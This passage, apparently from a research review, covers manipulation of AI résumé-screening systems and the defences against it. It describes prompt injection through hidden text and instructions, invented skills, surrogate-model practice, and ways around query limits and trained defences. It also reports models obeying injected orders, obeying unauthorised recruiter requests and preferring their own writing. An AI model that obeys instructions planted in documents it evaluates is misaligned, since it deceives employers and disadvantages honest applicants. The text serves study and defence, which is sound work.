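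The order of the résumés can matter more than an edit. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. Applicants can't normally choose their position, but these effects would make tests on a live system less reliable.

### Do models prefer résumés they wrote themselves?

An applicant may also gain an advantage by having a chatbot rewrite the résumé, without hiding or inventing anything. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents and roughly the usual length. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without being told who wrote them.

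The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often the model chose its own text and how often it chose the other:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{chooses its own}) - P(\text{chooses the other})$$

The larger models' bias toward their own summaries was between 67% and 82% after adjustment for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means that it picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

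Better writing doesn't seem to explain all of this preference. Human reviewers compared a sample of the summaries, and the three models tested this way favoured their own even when the reviewers thought the human version was better. The preference was weaker but remained when the models only polished the applicant's existing summary, which is closer to how people use them.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this might affect a shortlist. Each pool had five people, each with two summaries, one written by a human and one by the model doing the judging. The model then chose four of the ten summaries for interviews. Its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, and the gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

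The main comparisons gave the model only the two summaries, without a job description. The effect is probably smaller when the model reads whole résumés for a particular job, because the facts of a candidate's career then matter more.

### How much does it help to know the employer's model?

A gray-box attacker who knows which model the employer uses could have that model write their résumé. An applicant who doesn't know this can probably get most of the benefit from any strong chatbot, because Xu and colleagues found that preferences between models were much weaker than the preference for machine-written text over human text. After adjusting for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

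Knowing which model the employer uses helps an applicant little in choosing between the two sentences that Baxi and colleagues tested, an order and praise. An applicant who didn't know the model could use the order, which did much better than praise on GPT-4o-mini and almost as well as praise on DeepSeek when the résumés were equal. Knowing that the employer used DeepSeek would mainly let them use praise instead, which they wouldn't have to hide from a recruiter.

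An attacker who knows which model ranks the résumés could practise by running the same model with their own prompt and seeing which instructions it follows. The results would probably carry over to other documents, since Yin and colleagues found that the models easiest to manipulate on general web passages were also the easiest to manipulate on specialised collections, with a correlation of 0.97.

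Practising on a different model would be less reliable. In Mu and colleagues' comparison of 463 pairs, one model rated 80% of the applicants at least a potential match and another only 20%. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated shortlisted from rejected applicants ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. A résumé that scores 65 might therefore pass on one model and fail on another.

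### What would full access add?

Attackers can also optimise text token by token against language models, as the gradient attacks described earlier do against embedding models. Yin and colleagues review several such attacks on language models that rank products or web pages. Early attacks could raise a product's rank with unreadable text, while later ones also optimise for fluency so a person is less likely to notice. Some of the optimised text also works on other models, but producing it often requires long searches or white-box access.

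Optimisation can hardly raise the success rate on models that already follow plain-English instructions more than 95% of the time. It could still help an attacker disguise the text or manipulate a model that doesn't follow ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini left more room for improvement in tests by Baxi and colleagues, but its weights are private, so an attacker would have to prepare the text on another model and hope it also worked on GPT-4o-mini. The résumé experiments described here all used fixed, hand-written text, so they don't show how much optimisation would add in hiring.

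Even hand-written text transfers well between models. Qian and colleagues used the same replacement criterion on large models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each model ranked the altered passage first more than 94% of the time.

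## Which defences work against which attacker?

A defence can only stop attackers who need what it removes. Secrecy hides how the ranker works, and query limits restrict testing résumés on it, but most of the applicants described so far rely on neither knowledge of the ranker nor tests. Other defences prevent applicants from hiding text in a résumé, or prevent the résumé's text from influencing the model that reads it.

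### Does it help to keep the ranker secret?

Keeping the ranking model secret makes some attacks harder, because an applicant who can't calculate scores directly has to test résumés on the real system or on a substitute model.

The usual objection in computer security to relying on secrecy is that secrets get out and are hard to replace. An employer can change a leaked password in a minute, but changing a ranker means choosing and testing a new one. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning from Hardt and colleagues (2016) that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Outsiders can learn about a secret rule from leaks or from its decisions. For example, volunteers in Germany collected people's credit data to try to reconstruct the secret algorithm used by SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. In hiring, the secret may be just a few key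 skills that a recruiter could tell a friend, and some laws already require employers to disclose part of it.

Keeping the ranker secret may slow down a careful search, but it does little to stop an applicant who copies terms from the job description or hides instructions for a language model. The job description is the most useful document for an attacker, and all the words used in the 2021 keyword attack came from it.

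### When does secrecy hurt the employer?

Secrecy can make decisions less accurate even if nothing leaks. Ghalme and colleagues proved this for a model in which a decision-maker, such as a bank or an employer, accepts or rejects applicants. The model makes these assumptions:

- Each applicant is either qualified or unqualified, and altering the application doesn't change that.
- Altering an application has a cost, which the employer can calculate. Applicants pay it only if they expect it to turn a rejection into an acceptance and to be worth the price.
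- The employer chooses a rule that allows for this, for example by setting a higher bar than it would if nobody adapted.
- If the rule is public, applicants respond to it exactly. If it is secret, they estimate it from a sample of earlier applications and decisions, and respond to their estimate.
- The employer uses the same rule whether or not it is secret.

They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. Let *E* be the share of applicants who would get a different decision if the rule were secret. The researchers prove that all of these applicants go from acceptance to rejection, and that secrecy increases errors whenever

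$$E > 2 \times \text{error rate when the rule is public}$$

Suppose a public rule makes the wrong decision about 50 of 1,000 applicants, and keeping it secret would turn 120 acceptances into rejections. At most 50 of those 120 can be unqualified people the public rule accepted by mistake. The other 70 or more are qualified, so the secret rule makes at least 70 errors instead of 50.

Secrecy hurts qualified people because the employer has raised the passing threshold and expects them to make an effort to reach it. If they don't know the threshold, some aim too low and others don't try. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 earlier decisions to learn from, the loss was still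 about 4 points, because many applicants changed just enough to pass their estimate of the rule and fell short of the real one.

In one simulated case, an applicant would have got a loan without changing anything. But the lender had turned down all but one of the people the applicant could learn from, so the applicant altered the application and was refused. A job applicant could make the same mistake by cutting relevant experience to make room for keywords that don't affect the ranking.

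Secrecy can also reduce the employer's errors if most of the people it keeps out are unqualified. The researchers found cases where this happened. In some cases, an employer that did not account for applicants adapting but kept its rule secret did better than one with the best possible public rule.

The result doesn't transfer directly to hiring. The model puts no limit on the number of acceptances, but if an employer has only ten interviews to offer and a qualified applicant misses out, someone else gets the interview and may be just as good. Job applicants also rarely see other people's résumés alongside the decisions on them. Many employers have probably never adjusted their ranker for gaming, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The result still shows that an employer can't assume secrecy is harmless.

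Secrecy also affects some applicants more than others. In the loan simulation, people with few connections had fewer decisions to learn from and made worse estimates. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which people may see results only for others like themselves, and this unequal access leads to unfair outcomes between groups. In hiring, an applicant with a friend at the company has a similar advantage.

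### What if applicants learn from past rules?

An employer might regularly change a secret rule to try to stay ahead of applicants. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule but know the old ones and respond to a weighted average of them. Each old rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

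Compared with a public rule, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in some cases, which is tenfold if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different applications that people can alter to look the same.

Part of the damage comes from applicants who can't succeed but change their applications anyway because the rule is secret. Their changes make it harder for the employer to tell applicants apart. If the rule were public, these applicants could see that no change would help and would leave their applications alone.

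These are worst-case bounds, and a typical employer might see a much smaller effect. The proof also assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the employer learns after each decision whether the applicant was qualified. Employers rarely learn this about applicants they reject.

In the admissions model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, everyone knows the rule and competes for limited places. If effort is equally hard for everyone, publishing the criteria leaves the ranking unchanged once everyone has adapted, although it may lead them all to do extra work without improving their rank.

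Liu and colleagues also studied partly random selection, which makes a high rank less valuable to an attacker. An employer with 250 applicants could draw ten names at random from the top 50 instead of interviewing the top ten. An attack that lifts someone from 60th place to fifth would then give them a 20% chance of an interview rather than a certain one. In the model, more randomness reduces pressure on applicants and, under certain conditions, gives disadvantaged groups better access. But it also means the institution admits weaker candidates on average, although a scheme with three levels of probability can sometimes be better for it than taking the top scorers. Effort in the model is a real improvement, so the results don't show how well a lottery would work against fake skills.

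### How much do query limits slow an attacker down?

An attacker who has to test résumés on the employer's system is easier to obstruct. The baseline is the search that needs 51 queries to test 50 keywords.

Limiting each applicant to one submitted version a day makes the search take 51 days, longer than many vacancies stay open. An attacker with 51 identities could finish in one day, so how well the limit works depends on how well the employer checks identity.

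**Delayed replies.** If replies take two weeks, an attacker with 51 identities can send every version at once and have all the results in two weeks. Greedy selection of ten keywords takes 20 weeks, however many identities the attacker has, because each of the ten rounds depends on the result of the previous one. Scoring applications only after the closing date removes feedback completely and still lets honest applicants correct mistakes before then.

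**Coarse feedback.** Suppose the software shows a 25-point band instead of a score, and a keyword is worth two points. Adding the keyword changes the band only if the résumé is within two points of the next band, which is true of about 8% of résumés if their scores are evenly spread. Most single-keyword tests would therefore show no change.

But an attacker can get round this by moving the résumé close to the boundary. They put the 50 keywords in any order and find how many they have to add before the band changes, which takes about six queries if they halve the range each time. They then remove the keyword that changed the band and try each unused one in its place. This takes fewer than 60 queries in total, provided that adding a keyword never lowers the score and the ranker is consistent. The attacker learns only which keywords raise the score enough to cross the boundary, but that may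 be all they need. So bands on their own offer much less protection than they seem to.

**Detection of near-identical résumés.** The test versions are easy to recognise because they differ by a single word. A 500-word résumé contains 496 runs of five consecutive words. If two versions each add a different keyword at the end, they share all 496 runs and each has one run the other lacks. Software that compares these runs would rate the two versions 99.6% identical.

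The attacker could have a chatbot reword every version, but rewording also changes the score. If rewording typically moves the résumé by five places and a keyword raises it by five, the attacker needs eight reworded copies of each version to see the keyword's effect. That means 408 queries instead of 51, which would take more than a year at a limit of one a day.

None of these measures affects a no-query attacker, who writes the text in advance and submits it once, or an attacker who practises on a public stand-in for the employer's system. Query limits mainly stop applicants who search systematically for text that works on a live system, and there is little evidence that such applicants exist. These limits matter more for vendors whose career sites or employer accounts return match ratings on demand.

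### Who else needs the same access?

Honest applicants use feedback too. A rejected applicant who sees a low score might discover that the parser missed their degree. Coarse or delayed feedback hides such errors. A duplicate detector may also flag someone who uploads a corrected résumé or uses the same one to apply for three similar jobs.

Submission limits and duplicate detectors hinder outside auditors even more, because their tests look like an attack. To check for bias, Roy and colleagues put 400 first names, associated with men and women in five racial and ethnic groups, on otherwise identical résumés. They found statistically significant score differences in 29 comparisons between groups on Nemotron-3-Ultra, and none on the other three models. A limit of one submission a day would have made this test take more than a year, and a duplicate detector would have flagged nearly all of the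 résumés.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations routinely use trade secrecy and the fear of gaming as excuses for deliberate secrecy, and that applicants have only limited power to game even a fully transparent system. It describes a résumé-screening program at Amazon that disadvantaged women. Amazon discovered this by testing the program, which an outsider without access couldn't have done.

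An employer can avoid most of this conflict by giving auditors a separate account that has no query limit and logs every test. Applicants could get a single explanation after the decision, which helps them find errors but is of little use to an attacker who needs dozens of answers.

### Can software find hidden text?

Hidden text is the only attack that researchers have found in large numbers of real résumés, and employers can look for it directly. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both.

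The rule-based detector flags any text in a PDF that is very small, close in colour to the background, or almost invisible when software draws the page. A language model then classifies the flagged text as attempted manipulation or an accident. Only about 2% of résumés need this second step, which keeps the cost low.

The image-comparison detector gives a model pictures of every page of the résumé, as a person would see them, and the full text that a parser extracts. The model looks for extracted text that doesn't appear in the pictures and judges whether someone hid it deliberately.

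The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples of the results by hand. The last row of the table gives estimates of how many genuine cases each detector caught, out of all those found by at least one of them.

| | Rule-based | Image comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
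| Share of known cases caught | 94% | 77% |

Checking 10,000 résumés therefore costs about $1 with the rule-based detector and $134 with the image-comparison detector. The rule-based detector's false alarms came mostly from decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers. The image-comparison detector sometimes reported that visible text was hidden. It also timed out on some long résumés, so an employer would have to decide how to handle those it couldn't finish checking.

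By these estimates, the rule-based detector would wrongly flag about one honest applicant in 550, which matters if a flag means automatic rejection. An employer could instead act only when both detectors flag a résumé, since all 100 such résumés checked by hand were genuine cases. But that would miss nearly 30% of the genuine cases that at least one detector found.

### Why do general detectors fail?

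Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections.

| Detector | Injections found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found most of the injections only because it flagged nearly every résumé. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for instructions, but more than 90% of the injections in real résumés are data, such as lists of skills. Once a parser has extracted the text, a hidden list of programming languages looks like any other line in the résumé. If the test set had the same mix as real résumés, only about ten of the 100 cases contained instructions, so PromptArmor and PromptGuard may have found many of the cases they were designed for.

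The comparison favours the two hireEZ detectors because both had already flagged all 100 test cases. It shows that general detectors miss cases that the hireEZ detectors find, but not how many cases all the detectors miss.

Visible, plausible keywords pass all of these detectors. The hireEZ detectors flag differences between the page and the extracted text, but visible keywords appear in both. The general detectors flag suspicious wording, but "Python" or "budget management" isn't suspicious. The employer has no reason to block keywords that are true and can't tell from the page which ones are false.

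The researchers didn't test their detectors against applicants who know how they work, although the code is public. Such an applicant could adjust the formatting until the rule-based detector no longer flags it, but this would make the text easier for a person to see. The applicant could also try to influence the language model that judges the hidden text, since the model reads what the applicant wrote.

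An employer could instead rank applicants only on text a person can see, by discarding invisible text or reading the text from an image of the page. This makes hidden text useless without accusing anyone, so a leftover watermark doesn't harm an honest applicant. Mu and colleagues recommend removing zero-size and off-screen text and keeping the original file for later checks, but they didn't measure how well this works.

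### Can a prompt stop a model from obeying a résumé?

Some defences accept that an applicant's instructions may reach the language model and try to make it ignore them. The cheapest is a change to the prompt. Roy and colleagues compared five ways of presenting a résumé:

- as plain text with no protection
- after a warning that the résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions
- after the same warning, with a marker at the start and end of the résumé
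- after the warning, with a special character in place of every space in the résumé
- after the warning, with the whole résumé in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols

Replacing the spaces in a résumé with a marker character labels all of it as the applicant's text. Markers only at the start and end are easier to lose track of in a long document.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack in the test. With MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the warning and replaced spaces greatly reduced compliance. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions in the résumé, so an employer using it shouldn't expect the fall to below 6% that the paper's introduction reports.

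The same study tested attackers inside the company, such as a recruiter who asks the model to waive a requirement they aren't authorised to waive. With no rules about who could ask for what, the models obeyed 65% of these requests. When the prompt listed each user's permissions, the rate fell to 6%, and marking the user's text reduced it to about 1%. Three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request. The software has to establish who the user is, because a model can't verify a name that someone types into a message.

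Mu and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model to reject any candidate who is trying to cheat. When the attack text was at the end of the résumé, this prompt reduced attack success from 50.5% to 2.1% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 53.8% to 51.2% on Qwen3 8B without reasoning. An employer therefore has to test such a prompt on the model it uses.

### Does training work better than a prompt?

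Mu and colleagues also trained a model to point out instructions that don't belong in a text and not follow them. For the training data, they took 10,000 ordinary tasks, each with an instruction and some text to work on, and inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in the text. The method, which they call FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation), needs no résumés. It adjusts only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model, but the employer or vendor needs a model it can train.

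The table shows how often each type of injected text raised a résumé's label. The last row shows how many résumés the model accepted as at least a potential match when nobody attacked.

| | No defence | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Altered job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
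| Accepted without an attack | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The prompt had almost no effect on altered job requirements, the most successful attack. Training helped more against that attack, and combining the two worked best on every type of text.

With both defences, the model rejected about 42% of the applicants it would otherwise have accepted, none of whom had injected anything. Attack success may have fallen partly because the model became stricter with everyone, rather than better at spotting manipulation. It is hard to say how many of the extra rejections were mistakes, because people disagree about who is suitable. Three reviewers labelled 61 pairs for the same study, and all agreed on whether there was any match for only 25.

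### What could an attacker who knows the defence do?

Mu and colleagues used the same texts whether or not a defence was in place, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt. The published figures still give some idea of what such an attacker could gain.

With no defence, injected text in the training experiment worked best at the end of the résumé, where it succeeded 52% of the time. With both defences, it succeeded only 9% of the time there, but 21% of the time in fields such as the applicant's name or current job. An attacker who knew about the defences could therefore more than double their chances by moving the text. They could also choose altered job requirements, which still worked 41% of the time on average.

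An attacker who wrote new text to beat the defence might do better still, judging by the 13 broken defences cited in NIST's taxonomy. One of the web-search studies described earlier tested attackers who adapt. Training the ranker to push down pages that had risen sharply helped less against attackers who updated their surrogate model than against those who only added the query's words.

Choosing a model that is naturally harder to manipulate may not stop an attacker who tailors text to that model. Flan-T5 resisted nearly all the injected instructions that Yin and colleagues tested, but those were standard texts that other researchers had written for other models. Yin and colleagues did not try to find text that works on Flan-T5.

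### Can software extract facts instead of asking for a verdict?

An employer can limit what the language model decides by using structured extraction. The software sorts the résumé into fields such as skills, employers and dates, and a fixed rule then compares those fields with the job. Extraction may discard instructions to the model written in the résumé, but it does not remove hidden or invented skills.

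A related defence is to ask the model whether each qualification is present, absent or unclear, then combine the answers using a rule the employer sets. Roy and colleagues tested this without an attack, by removing three required qualifications from each résumé. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the missing evidence 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 26%. Separate answers are easier for a recruiter to check than a single verdict, but an attacker can still influence them, as the false justifications described earlier show. The study didn't compare the two formats under attack.

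### What can checking claims and human review add?

An invented skill can get past all the defences above if it is visible and plausible. To catch it, the employer has to compare the claim with something outside the résumé, such as a reference, a certificate or a short test. It doesn't matter how much the attacker knows about the ranker, because the check doesn't use the ranker.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to rely more on such evidence. In its model, an employer hires a fixed share of applicants using what it can observe about their quality and what they report about themselves. The more applicants differ in how easily they can produce a favourable application, the closer the best rule for society gets to choosing on observable quality alone. The model counts applicants' wasted effort as a loss to society, so an employer that cares only about its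 own results might still want the reports.

Checking every applicant would be expensive, but an employer can check only those above or near the cutoff. If ten applicants get interviews and the employer finds a false claim among them, it should also consider the person in 11th place, whom the false claim pushed out. Otherwise the employer punishes the attacker without helping the person who lost the interview.

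Human review works best when the reviewer reads the original page. Hidden text has no direct effect on them, and they may notice implausible claims, as The Markup's staff did when an applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary may accept its errors. Roy and colleagues cite research in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Reviewers also can't correct mistakes about applicants they never see, so an employer would need to have some résumés from below the cutoff read too.

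The table compares the defences by the attacker's level of access. "Black-box" here means an attacker who can query the employer's system. The last column shows whether any of the studies above tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

| Defence | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | No-query | Tested against an attacker who knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about the ranker | No effect | Hides the remaining details | Forces the attacker to test | Little effect | No; it fails once the secret is out |
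| Query limits | No effect | Little effect if a stand-in works | Can turn 51 queries into hundreds | No effect | No |
| Partly random selection | Makes a high rank less valuable | Same | Same | Same | Only in theory, where applicants know the rule |
| Hidden-text detection | Attacker can test formatting in advance | Same, if they know the detector | Attacker may learn from rejections | Catches most known cases; misses visible text | No |
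| Warnings and marked text | Unknown | Attacker can practise if they know the model | Attacker can look for text that still works | Strong on some models, weak on Nemotron | No |
| Training to notice instructions | Unknown | Attacker can move or change the text | Same | Reduces success but rejects more honest applicants | No |
| Structured extraction | May block orders, not false skills | Same | Same | Same | No |
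| Checking claims | Can expose false claims, whatever the attacker knows | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Human review of the original page | Can expose implausible claims | Same | Same | Same | No |
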